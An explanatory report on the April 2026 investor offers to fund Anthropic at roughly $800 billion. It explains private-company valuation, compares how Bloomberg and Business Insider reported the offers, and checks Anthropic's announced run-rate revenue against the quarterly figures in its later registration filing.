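# The April 2026 offers to invest in Anthropic at an $800 billion valuation

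## How a private company gets a price, and Anthropic's price before April 2026

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. In mid-April 2026, journalists reported that investors had offered to fund it at a valuation of about $800 billion, more than double the $380 billion of its February funding round, and that the company had not accepted. Its shares did not trade on any stock exchange, so nobody could look up a price. Anyone estimating its value had to rely on indirect evidence, and the natural starting point was the February round, because investors had actually paid for shares in it.

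Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company sells access to Claude. Businesses pay to call the model from their own software through a programming interface (an API), programmers use a coding tool called Claude Code, and individuals subscribe to the Pro and Max plans. When it closed its September 2025 funding round, Anthropic (2025) reported more than 300,000 business customers.

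### From one share price to a valuation

A listed company gets a new price whenever its shares trade on the exchange. A private company gets one far less often, most importantly in a funding round, when it creates new shares and sells them to investors at a negotiated price per share. Rounds are lettered in order (Series A, Series B and so on). The buyers usually receive preferred stock, which the US securities regulator's glossary (SEC, 2024) describes as an ownership stake with rights that come ahead of those of common stockholders. One such right is a liquidation preference, which gives holders a claim on the proceeds ahead of common stockholders if the company is sold or shuts down.

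The valuation that newspapers print is that negotiated price multiplied by the total number of shares in the company. Gornall and Strebulaev use Square, a payments company, as an example in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*. In October 2014, Square raised $150 million by selling 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each. It had 388 million shares in all, which at that price gave a valuation of $6 billion. The investors had bought 2.5 percent of the shares, but the formula applied their price to all of them.

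The share count in this formula is "fully diluted". Silicon Legal's *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) defines that as the number of shares that would exist if every option (including those not yet granted), warrant, convertible note and preferred share became common stock.

Gornall and Strebulaev argue that Square was worth less than $6 billion because its new shares were worth more than its old ones. Square had promised buyers of the new shares at least $18.56 per share if it went public. When it did so a year later at $9, it gave them extra shares to make up the difference, at the other shareholders' expense. Pricing all 388 million shares at $15.46 therefore overstates the total. Their model puts Square's fair value at $2.2 billion. Across 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, the reported figure exceeded their estimate of fair value by an average of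 48 percent, and by at least 5 percent in every case.

Anthropic's terms look simpler in *Anthropic stock*, a summary of the company's funding rounds by Forge, a marketplace for private shares. Each series of preferred stock converts into common stock one for one, carries a claim to one times its purchase price, and ranks equally with the others. A new investor's share is therefore still worth somewhat more than an employee's. If someone bought the whole company for $200 billion, investors who had put in $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation could take back their $30 billion, while a proportional split would give them about $16 billion. But if the summary is complete, Anthropic's investors have no promise about a public offering like the one Square made, and Anthropic's valuation should be overstated by much less than Square's was.

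### The Series G round of February 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced on 12 February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion in its Series G round. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and the investment firm Coatue led the round, with D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX as co-leads. Anthropic and GIC (2026) both said that the money would go to frontier research, product development and more computing infrastructure.

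Two valuations belong to this round. The pre-money valuation is the agreed value of the company before the new investment, and the post-money valuation adds the investment to it:

$350 billion (pre-money) + $30 billion (new money) = $380 billion (post-money)

The new investors put in $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, which gave them 7.9 percent of the company and left the earlier owners with 92.1 percent. Someone who owned 1 percent before the round owned about 0.92 percent afterwards, a reduction called dilution. The value of that stake didn't change at the agreed price, since 1 percent of $350 billion and 0.92 percent of $380 billion are both about $3.5 billion.

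Forge gives the main price in the round as $259.14 a share. At that price, the $380 billion valuation implies about 1.47 billion shares in the whole company. Forge counts about 128 million new shares created in the round, so fewer than one in eleven shares were part of the sale that set the price for the rest.

The $380 billion price is better evidence than an offer or an estimate because the buyers committed real money. But both lead investors already owned Anthropic shares from 2025, and a higher price in the new round would raise the paper value of those holdings. Anthropic also said that the $30 billion total included part of the sums that Microsoft and Nvidia had already promised, so not all of it came from investors assessing the company afresh. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis built on company statements and filings, dates those promises to November 2025 and puts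 them at up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from Nvidia. Microsoft sells Anthropic computing capacity and Nvidia makes chips on which Claude runs, so each had a commercial reason to invest besides the expected return on the shares. Still, $380 billion was a negotiated price for a minority stake, agreed in February, and it stayed the official figure because no new round had replaced it.

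Reports use both valuations for the same round, often without a label. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) uses the post-money figure. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value (2)* (2026) compares the April offers with the $350 billion pre-money figure, while The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers* (2026) compares them with $380 billion. A reader who sees both numbers may think the company gained or lost $30 billion between articles. The choice also changes the size of the increase, because $800 billion is 2.3 times $350 billion but 2.1 times $380 billion. For an existing shareholder, the relevant comparison is between the old post-money valuation and the new pre-money one, because the number of shares is the same at both points unless the company has issued more in between.

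### Earlier valuations

Anthropic had raised money at far lower prices not long before. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first institutional round of $124 million in 2021, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Forge puts the valuation in that round at about $623 million. In March 2025, Anthropic announced a Series E round at almost a hundred times that valuation (Anthropic, 2025). The table shows the last three rounds before April 2026, with valuations from Anthropic's announcements and each round's main share price from Forge.

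| Date | Round | Money raised | Post-money valuation | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | $56.09 |
| 2 September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | $140.97 |
| 12 February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | $259.14 |

Between March 2025 and February 2026, the valuation grew 6.2-fold but the share price grew 4.6-fold, because Anthropic issued new shares. Dividing valuation by price gives about 1.10 billion shares in March 2025 and 1.47 billion in February 2026, an increase of a third. The rise in valuation therefore overstates what an early shareholder gained, because part of it is money that later investors put in.

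### Offers that a company did not ask for

In an ordinary round, a company decides to raise money and then looks for investors. An investor makes a preemptive offer when it proposes to fund a company that has not opened a round. Harris (2019) wrote *A Guide to Preemptive Funding Offers* from experience at Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises young companies. He says that "an offer is only an offer if it is a term sheet", meaning the document in which an investor puts the proposed terms in writing, and warns that anything less is an attempt to get the founder to reveal more. This distinction matters for the April 2026 offers because a newspaper can use the word "offer" for either a signed document or an enthusiastic conversation.

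Harris thought investors usually move early because they expect the company to start raising soon and want to invest before their competitors. In *Preemptive Rounds*, Gil adds two reasons. Venture funds had grown so large that they needed to own more of the few companies that might produce enormous returns. They had also seen that buying again at a much higher price could pay off, as with Airbnb at $5 billion. Gil defines a preemptive round more narrowly than usual, as one in which the price rises without any material progress by the company. Anthropic in April would not fit this definition well, because it had by then reported a large rise in sales since February.

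An early offer saves a company months of work, but the terms may be poor because a single bidder has no rival to beat. Harris (2019) studied 120 American Series A rounds and found that founders who took preemptive offers gave up about 1.4 percent more of their companies, on average, for less money. Most of the difference seemed to come from founders who had talked to only one investor. Those who talked to several gave up about 2 percent less than those who talked to one, and raised about $900,000 more. These were very young companies, so the percentages are a poor guide to a deal in the tens of billions. The bargaining problem probably applies better to such a deal, and several simultaneous offers, such as Anthropic reportedly had, would reduce it.

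Sought-after startups often receive such proposals and turn them down, according to The American Bazaar's summary of a Business Insider report on the April offers. *The Preemptive Funding Offer* (Cummings 2025) explains why a company that does not need the money might decline. A high price now raises the price expected in any later sale, and more capital brings more pressure to grow. If the business keeps growing, the company can also raise money later at a higher valuation and give up less of itself. In the Series G, for example, raising $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion gave the new investors 7.9 percent of the company. At $700 billion, the same sum would have given them 4.1 percent. The risk of waiting is that the price may fall. A refusal does not by itself show that the company thought the offer too low, since it may have had no present use for the cash.

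### Revenue and other ways of selling shares

Investors in a fast-growing company often look at run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $1 billion last month has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned far less over the past twelve months. Anthropic gave its run rate as $14 billion when it announced the Series G round. A revenue multiple is a valuation divided by yearly revenue, so Anthropic's $380 billion valuation was about 27 times its run rate. Using the run rate this way assumes that the recent pace will last. That is less certain under usage-based billing, in which customers pay for the computing they use instead of a fixed fee per user, because they can cut their spending at any time by using the product less.

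Investors and employees can also sell their existing shares of a private company to other investors outside a funding round, on what is called the secondary market. The company receives no money from these sales. Multiplying the price per share by the company's total number of shares gives an implied valuation. This is the same calculation as for the Series G, but it is usually based on sales of far fewer shares.

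A tender offer is a more orderly sale that the company organizes. The company sets the price and chooses the investors, and employees may then sell some of their shares to them.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on terms agreed in advance, sometimes at well below the current share price. Forge's record of the Series G round shows about 2.1 million new shares sold at $233.22, 10 percent below the main price of $259.14, and another 13.3 million sold at $20.93, a price that also appears in both of the 2025 rounds. Forge does not give the reason for the lower prices, but convertible notes or a similar arrangement probably explain them. The $380 billion valuation includes those 13.3 million shares at $259.14 each, or $3.4 billion in total, although the buyers paid $278 million for them.

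### Events of April 2026

- Early April: Anthropic completes a tender offer for employees at a $350 billion valuation, according to the company blog of Enterprise DNA.
- 6 April: Anthropic announces a chip agreement with Google and Broadcom and a run rate above $30 billion, as AllMind records.
- By 15 April: Anthropic has released its Claude Mythos model through a program named Project Glasswing, as The Next Web notes.
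- 15 April: Bloomberg Law carries the report of several investor offers at about $800 billion or higher.
- 20 April: Amazon invests $5 billion and agrees to invest up to $20 billion more, as AllMind records.
- During April: Google announces an initial $10 billion investment, part of a commitment of up to $40 billion, according to KSL.
- 29 April: Anthropic is weighing offers above $900 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026).

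## What the press reported about the offers

The $800 billion figure comes from reports by Business Insider and Bloomberg, both of which relied on unnamed sources. Both reported that several investors had approached Anthropic, but they differed slightly on the price.

### The two original reports

Business Insider published first, on Tuesday 14 April 2026. Bergman's *Sources* put the valuations at "as high as $800 billion". Reuters relayed the story that evening in one sentence, in Shah's (2026) *Anthropic draws VC interest at up to $800 billion valuation*.

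Bloomberg followed within hours. An early update, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026), is timestamped 12:06 AM UTC on 15 April. That was still the evening of 14 April in the United States, so both dates appear in later accounts. In *Anthropic attracts investor offers at US$800 bil valuation*, Mascarenhas, Torrence and three colleagues credited Business Insider with some of the details but also had their own sources.

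| | Business Insider | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the offers | Venture capital firms | Investors |
| How many offers | "Multiple" | "Several" |
| Valuation | "As high as $800 billion" | "About $800 billion or higher" |
| Earlier valuation used for comparison | $380 billion | $350 billion, pre-money |

"As high as $800 billion" makes that figure the top of a range, while "about $800 billion or higher" puts it near the bottom. Offers at $500 billion, $600 billion and $800 billion would fit the first description but not the second. If both organizations were describing the same offers, both can be right only if every offer was close to $800 billion. It is at least as likely that their sources knew of different offers, or that one source gave a pre-money valuation and another a post-money one. Together, the reports support the conclusion that at least one investor proposed a price near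 $800 billion. Bloomberg's headline, which used "over $800 billion", made a slightly stronger claim than its story.

Bloomberg also reported that Anthropic had "so far resisted" the approaches, which falls short of a refusal, and that its discussions with investors were at an early stage. One source told Mascarenhas and colleagues that Anthropic had not ruled out raising money in the coming months. The reporters added that it might not accept the investors' terms or raise money at an $800 billion valuation. By 1:00 PM UTC on 15 April, the version at Bloomberg Law had this qualification in its second paragraph.

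Some later accounts dropped the qualification. On 30 April, The Decoder's *Anthropic approaches $1 trillion valuation as revenue grows fivefold* reported that Anthropic had turned down several offers, "apparently holding out for a higher number". The article cited Bloomberg, but Bloomberg Law had again used "resisted" the day before, so "turned down" was a rewording, not a new fact. In an update on 8 May, The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had deliberately delayed the round until several computing deals were in place. That account fits a postponement better than a rejection.

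### What the reports left out

Neither Bloomberg's story nor the published summaries of Business Insider's story named any bidders or reported how much each wanted to invest, what rights the new shares would carry, or whether anyone had put an offer in writing. Bloomberg's reference to "investors' terms" suggests that some proposals included terms, but it does not establish that Anthropic held a term sheet, which is Harris's test of a real offer.

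The missing sums matter because a high price is easier to support for a small stake than for a large one. At a post-money valuation of $800 billion, $1 billion buys 0.125% of the company, and a single enthusiastic fund could offer that much. Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February, and finding enough buyers for another $30 billion at more than twice the price would be much harder. "Several offers" could describe either three small offers or three offers to lead a full round.

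Nor did the reports specify whether $800 billion was a pre-money or a post-money valuation. Suppose that the new round was to raise $50 billion, the amount that the press later reported Anthropic was seeking. The two readings then give existing shareholders different results:

- If $800 billion was pre-money, the existing shares were worth $800 billion, or 2.11 times the February post-money valuation. With no change in the number of shares, the February price of $259.14 a share would rise to about $546.
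- If $800 billion was post-money, the existing shares were worth $750 billion, or 1.97 times the February valuation. The price would rise to about $511.

On the second reading, the offers would not quite have doubled the value of an existing share. For existing shareholders, the claim that the offers "more than doubled" Anthropic's valuation would then be true only if the round was smaller than $40 billion. Bloomberg compared the $800 billion with February's pre-money figure, which is some reason to think that its reporters understood $800 billion as pre-money too, but they did not say so.

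In its May update, The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that named Dragoneer, General Catalyst and Lightspeed Venture Partners among the investors interested in a different round, of up to $50 billion at a valuation of roughly $900 billion. One or more of them may have made offers in April, but their interest in May is not evidence that they did. Dragoneer, for example, had co-led the February round, so it had reason to join a new one whether or not it had made an offer in April.

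On 29 April, Bloomberg Law described the earlier approaches as "inbound proposals", which confirms that the investors had come to Anthropic. The headline of at least one article, TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic seeks investors at a valuation of $800bn* (2026), had reversed the direction, although its text described investors approaching the company. The direction matters because a serious offer to invest at $800 billion is evidence of demand at that price, whereas a company seeking money at that valuation is naming the price it hopes to get and may find no buyers.

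### Who had sources, and what they stood to gain

Many outlets carried the story, but the extra coverage adds little evidence. The three articles described here drew on only two original reports, from Bloomberg and Business Insider. Reuters covered both in *Anthropic draws VC interest at up to US$800 billion valuation* (2026) and said it could not immediately verify either. The Next Web attributed its figure to Bloomberg and shortened "about $800 billion or higher" to "approximately $800 billion". The American Bazaar summarized Business Insider and wrote that $800 billion would "nearly double" the current valuation, when it would more than double it.

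The Bloomberg and Business Insider reports are probably not fully independent. Bloomberg's reporters had read Business Insider's story, and the same person may have spoken to both organizations. But Bloomberg also gave a different price range, described Anthropic's response and reported something about the company's plans, which suggests it did further reporting. The most informative of these details, that Anthropic had not ruled out raising money, is also the least well supported, because Bloomberg attributed it to one person. An unsuccessful bidder would probably have known about the company's intentions only second-hand, so the source may have been closer to Anthropic, but that is a guess.

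The American Bazaar quoted Jared Quincy Davis, chief executive of the cloud company Mithril, who said of Anthropic that "they're crushing it", and the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz, who praised its Mythos model. Both had been speaking at a conference the week before. Their remarks help explain why investors might have wanted to buy, but neither man said he had made or seen an offer.

Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg and did not immediately respond to Reuters. Companies often decline to discuss fundraising whether a report is right or wrong, so its silence is weak evidence of whether the reports were true. Rao, who would lead the company's funding talks in May, was less of a public figure than Dario Amodei. The Information described him in a profile as a key force within Anthropic who stayed "far out of the spotlight".

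Several groups stood to gain from publicity about the offers, existing shareholders most directly. A 1 percent stake in Anthropic was worth $3.8 billion at the February price, and a new round at a pre-money valuation of $800 billion would raise it to $8 billion on paper. Anyone trying to sell existing shares could cite the reports to ask for a higher price. Anthropic could use them in bargaining with the next investors, and had another reason to welcome them because it was competing with OpenAI for capital while both companies prepared for possible stock-market listings.

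A leak might make a bidder look good by associating it with a sought-after company, but it would also tell rivals what offer they had to beat, so an investor who hoped to buy at $800 billion had good reason to keep quiet. Existing shareholders and people close to the company are therefore somewhat likelier sources than the bidders, though nothing published identifies the sources. Bloomberg explained their anonymity only by saying that the information was private.

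A Financial Times article published on the same day, reproduced by The Irish Times as *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026), illustrates how investors' holdings can shape what they tell reporters. It quoted several unnamed OpenAI investors criticizing that company's strategy. One, who had also backed Anthropic, said that buying into OpenAI's latest round made sense only if the company could list at $1.2 trillion or more, and that this was harder to justify when Anthropic, last valued at $380 billion, was cheaper. The article did not mention the new offers. If they were genuine, an investor could no longer count on buying at $380 billion, and most of Anthropic's price advantage had disappeared.

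None of this gives much reason to think that the offers were invented. Two news organizations with reputations to protect published similar accounts on the same day, and Bloomberg stood by its version two weeks later. The sources' interests give more reason to doubt the exact number. Without lying, someone who wanted Anthropic to look valuable could mention only the highest offer or describe an exploratory conversation as a proposal.

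### How much an unaccepted offer shows

Investment funds face the same problem when they have to value shares that nobody trades. Many follow the *Valuation Guidelines* (2025) from the International Private Equity and Venture Capital Valuation Board (IPEV). Venture capital associations in many countries, including the United States, endorse these guidelines. The aim is to estimate fair value, which KPMG (2026) defines as the price a holder would receive for an asset in an orderly sale between market participants on the date in question.

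The IPEV guidelines cover "indicative offers", and the April approaches fit that category well. In the December 2022 edition, IPEV (2023) said that a recent offer from an outside party may be a good indication of fair value, but that valuers should first consider the bidder's motives. An investor may deliberately bid high to open negotiations or gain access to the company, may attach strict conditions, or may lack the information to make a sound bid. Because an outsider can rarely tell which of these applies, IPEV concluded that such offers can support a valuation reached by other methods but are generally too weak to use alone. The December 2025 edition, which was in force when the offers became public, keeps this caution, according to KPMG.

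Gaining access to Anthropic is a plausible motive for the offers. The company was discussing a listing as soon as October, and an investor that wanted shares before then had to get its attention. Naming a high price while Anthropic was not selling carried little risk, because the investor could still withdraw or renegotiate after examining the accounts. But Anthropic might have accepted, and an investor that then backed out would have hurt its chances of joining a later round. One fund's misjudgment cannot explain offers from several investors, although funds that hear of each other's bids may be copying.

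An offer becomes stronger evidence of a company's value as it moves towards a completed sale. IPEV describes the stages as contract negotiations, a signed agreement and closing, when the money and shares change hands. The April offers had not reached contract negotiations. Even an agreed price needs an adjustment for uncertainty until the deal closes. By then, the seller has accepted the price, and the buyers have had their chance to investigate and can no longer withdraw.

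The $380 billion valuation from Anthropic's last funding round, in February, was not necessarily still right in April. IPEV states that the price of a recent investment "is not a default". Valuers must consider what has changed since, and Anthropic's reported run rate had more than doubled. A fund that held Anthropic shares at the end of April could reasonably have valued them above the February price and cited the offers as support, but the offers alone would not have justified using the $800 billion valuation.

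*A pressure cooker ready to explode* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that in late April Anthropic gave investors 48 hours to submit how much they wanted to invest. The company was now ready to sell. By 28 May, it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). This makes the earlier reports much easier to believe, since investors who would pay that price in May might well have offered $800 billion six weeks before. But the company's reported run rate had risen from $30 billion to about $45 billion in the meantime, so we can't tell from the May price what the April bidders would have paid if Anthropic had accepted.

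## Anthropic's revenue figures, checked against its later accounts

On 6 April 2026, eight days before the first report of the offers, Anthropic (2026) announced that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. This was the best public reason to think the company had become worth much more than its February valuation. Outsiders could not check the figure because Anthropic had not yet published any accounts. In October it filed its registration statement, and the quarterly revenue reported there agrees well with the April claim.

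### The run rate from December to April

Anthropic gave three of the four figures in the table below. The fourth, $19 billion, comes from press reports. The Information's *The Math Behind Anthropic's Mad Revenue Growth* dated it to the end of February, and Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) dated it to early March.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Who gave the figure | Growth per 30 days since the previous figure |
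|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Anthropic | |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic | 36 percent |
| End of February | $19 billion | Press reports | 77 percent |
| 6 April | Over $30 billion | Anthropic | 45 percent |

The intervals differ in length, so the last column converts each rise to a 30-day rate. The 77 percent for late February looks too high next to the other two. Anthropic may have measured the $14 billion some time before announcing it. If that was the run rate at the end of January, the first two growth rates become 53 and 39 percent. The average over the whole period, about 46 percent per 30 days, depends less on the exact measurement dates. At that pace, revenue doubles roughly every 55 days.

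### How Anthropic calculates the figure

Anthropic gave no formula in its April announcement. The Information had reported in March that OpenAI multiplied its revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, and that Anthropic took a similar approach. On 31 May, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (Willison (2026)) quoted a fuller version, which an unnamed person had given to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, found the same formula in the second amendment to the registration statement, which Anthropic filed in November:

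run-rate revenue = 13 × (usage fees for the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost exactly a year. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst profile of the company, attributes 79 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to usage fees and the other 21 percent to subscriptions.

Multiplying by 13 means that one strong month has a large effect. Take a company that normally collects $1 billion in usage fees every 28 days and $200 million a month in subscriptions:

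- In a normal month, its run rate is 13 × $1 billion + 12 × $0.2 billion = $15.4 billion.
- In a month when usage is 40 percent higher, its run rate is 13 × $1.4 billion + 12 × $0.2 billion = $20.6 billion.

The extra $400 million raised the company's run rate by $5.2 billion, but if usage then returns to normal, revenue for the year is only $15.8 billion. When sales keep rising, the formula instead understates the following year's revenue, because the last 28 days are soon out of date.

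A single customer might have a large effect on the run rate. In May, an AI consultant told Axios anonymously that a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use of Claude. Willison (2026) calculated that multiplying this by 12 would add $6 billion to the run rate. Anthropic's factor of 13 would add $6.5 billion, more than a fifth of the figure announced in April. But such spending would have been unusually high even for one of Anthropic's largest customers. According to Sacra, the top five supplied about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $185 million a month each. The story is therefore poor evidence that the April run rate included such a month.

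According to Ehsan, Anthropic cautions in its filing that the run rate is not a forecast, that nobody independent has verified it, and that holidays can affect it. It can also include revenue from customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic estimates such customers supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026. If the share was the same in April, they accounted for $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion of the $30 billion.

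The starting figure of $9 billion may be a little below Anthropic's normal level at the time, because the 28 days before the end of December include Christmas, when many offices close and business use of Claude probably falls. That would make the growth that followed look faster than it was.

### What drove the growth

The best measured cause of the growth is the coding tool Claude Code. In its February funding announcement, Anthropic put the tool's run rate at over $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the beginning of the year. Claude Code had therefore added at least $1.25 billion in about six weeks, or a quarter of the $5 billion rise in the whole company's run rate. Its weekly users had also doubled, its business subscriptions had quadrupled, and businesses now supplied more than half of its revenue. Programming as a whole probably contributed more, because other companies build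 coding products on Claude and pay Anthropic for access through the API.

The rise that followed was larger, from $14 billion to $30 billion, but Anthropic's April announcement included no figure for Claude Code or any other product. It did include the number of businesses each spending over $1 million "on an annualized basis". In February there were more than 500, compared with a dozen two years earlier, and by 6 April there were more than 1,000.

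If Anthropic annualized each customer's spending the same way as its own revenue, a business could enter that count by spending about $77,000 in 28 days, even if it had never spent anything before. Five hundred new customers just above the $1 million threshold would add only about $0.5 billion to the run rate, which rose by $16 billion. Most of the increase must have come from businesses far above the threshold, smaller customers, or individual subscribers.

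The filing has a stricter count, based on the revenue each customer actually generated over the previous twelve months. By 30 September, more than 1,900 customers had passed $1 million, and about 250 had passed $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Rijo also reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September. This measure usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, so existing customers were paying about nine times as much. Total revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times its level a year before. If the two comparisons cover similar periods, existing customers supplied roughly three quarters of the revenue, and growth came mainly from their using Claude much more. The split may have been different in April.

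In the February announcement, Philippe Laffont, the founder of Coatue, credited Anthropic's focus on "agentic coding", meaning AI that carries out programming tasks by itself. Coatue had just co-led the funding round, so he had reason to praise the company, but the Claude Code figures support his explanation.

The evidence that the Mythos model drove the growth is much weaker. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, praised Mythos in April when explaining why Anthropic impressed him, but he did not show that the model had brought in money. Anthropic did not mention Mythos when it announced the $30 billion run rate, which was calculated from a 28-day period that began around 10 March. Even in mid-April, it offered the model only through Project Glasswing. Mythos therefore probably contributed little or nothing to the $30 billion. It may still have raised the offers, because investors pay for the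 revenue they expect later. The published split between usage fees and subscriptions does not separate sales by model, so it cannot be used to determine how much Mythos earned after April.

### The check against filed revenue

The registration statement and its first amendment report revenue under standard accounting rules, which count sales when the company earns them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives $4.731 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion for the second, for a first-half total of $16.286 billion. Sacra gives $16.956 billion for the third quarter. The missing quarters of 2025 can be calculated by subtraction from the filed half-year, nine-month and full-year totals.

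| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.376 billion | | $1.5 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $0.787 billion | 109 percent | $3.1 billion |
| Q3 2025 | $1.382 billion | 76 percent | $5.5 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $2.040 billion | 48 percent | $8.2 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.731 billion | 132 percent | $18.9 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.555 billion | 144 percent | $46.2 billion |
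| Q3 2026 | $16.956 billion | 47 percent | $67.8 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 averaged well below an annual pace of $30 billion. That does not contradict the company's figures, because the annual pace was $9 billion at the start of the quarter and $30 billion at the end. The proper test is to compare the quarter's revenue with what a company would collect while growing from the first pace to the second.

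Suppose that the run rate grew by the same percentage every day. Its average over the quarter is then the difference between the final and initial values, divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio:

($30 billion − $9 billion) ÷ ln(30 ÷ 9) = $21 billion ÷ 1.204 = $17.4 billion

A quarter of a year at that average yields about $4.4 billion in revenue. Anthropic reported $4.7 billion, about 8 percent more.

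Ending the calculation on 31 March, the last day of the quarter and six days before the announcement, lowers the estimate to $4.1 billion. The run rate on this path would have been about $27.8 billion that day. But each run rate reflects sales over the previous four weeks, and in a company growing this fast, sales on the day itself are higher. Allowing for that delay raises the estimate to about $4.9 billion. The filed figure lies between the two, which is about as close a match as one could expect from inputs as rounded as "approximately $9 billion".

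A seriously inflated run rate would have produced a visible gap. If the true figure in early April had been $20 billion, the same calculation would give only $3.4 billion for the quarter.

The first quarter's revenue cannot rule out that March was an unusually strong month, since a late burst of spending would raise both the run rate and the quarter's revenue. The second quarter is a better test. Anthropic collected $11.6 billion between April and June, whereas it would have collected $7.5 billion if sales had stayed at the April pace, and less if they had fallen.

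The accounts also support the $9 billion run rate that Anthropic gave for the end of 2025. Revenue in the last quarter of that year corresponds to $8.2 billion a year, and a slightly lower figure is expected when sales are rising. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes CNBC's figure of 132 percent for growth in the following quarter, which confirms the subtraction. In February, Anthropic had said that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. The filed yearly revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, which is growth of 9.4-fold and then 11.9-fold. Yearly revenue and run rate are different measures, but the claim was at least about the right size.

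Some people doubted the $30 billion figure that Anthropic announced in April. Willison describes Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, as extremely skeptical of it. Willison argued in May that Anthropic was unlikely to lie, because deceiving the investors in its funding rounds would be securities fraud and the real numbers would come out when it filed for a listing. The filing largely supports his view. Its quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited and may still need a small correction, but an error large enough to prove the skeptics right would be extraordinary, because investors can sue over false statements in the filing.

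Leaked figures proved fairly accurate too. On 27 May, Kwok's *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story* put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion and cited a company forecast of $10.9 billion for the second quarter. The first figure was slightly too high and the second about 6 percent too low. By August, documents seen by Bloomberg and relayed by Fortune (2026) correctly put first-quarter revenue at $4.73 billion. This record gives some reason to trust the $19 billion run rate as well, although that figure came through the press.

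### Whether the revenue would last

An investor in April was paying for revenue that Anthropic had mostly not yet earned. Its revenue over the twelve months to 31 March was $8.9 billion, less than a third of its announced run rate of $30 billion a year. Over the next six months it earned $28.5 billion, almost as much as the run rate implied for a full year. The run rate turned out to be far too low as a prediction, but no one could have known that from the April figure, and there were good reasons to worry that sales might fall.

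Most importantly, customers had committed to little future spending. Contracted revenue that Anthropic had yet to earn was $10.8 billion at the end of June and $13.8 billion at the end of September, according to Sacra. Each figure was smaller than Anthropic's revenue for the quarter just ended. The lack of commitments mattered more because the company was moving towards usage-based billing for large customers.

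Kwok saw early signs of such cuts. Uber's technology chief said the company had used up its AI budget for the year by April, and Microsoft was reportedly reducing its use of Claude Code because costs were rising faster than budgets. Kwok does not give Claude's share of Uber's spending, but a customer that spends a year's budget in four months inflates a run rate. The formula projects spending of three times the budget, when the customer must find more money or stop.

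Anthropic also depended on a few large buyers. Sacra puts the top five customers' share of revenue at about 25 percent for the first nine months of 2026 and 21 percent for the third quarter alone. If these were the same five companies throughout, their share in the first half was about 29 percent, so losing one would have hurt Anthropic more in April than in September.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue growth slowed to about 47 percent in the third quarter, from 144 percent in the second. Lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, but without them growth would still have been only about 52 percent. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's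 finances, and says demand for Claude Code and the other products may have been nearing saturation.

Growth had also been about 48 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and it had been falling throughout that year. The first half of 2026 therefore looks like an exceptional burst, and the April offers came in the middle of it. Investors who had only the figures from December to April could not tell whether the faster growth would last.

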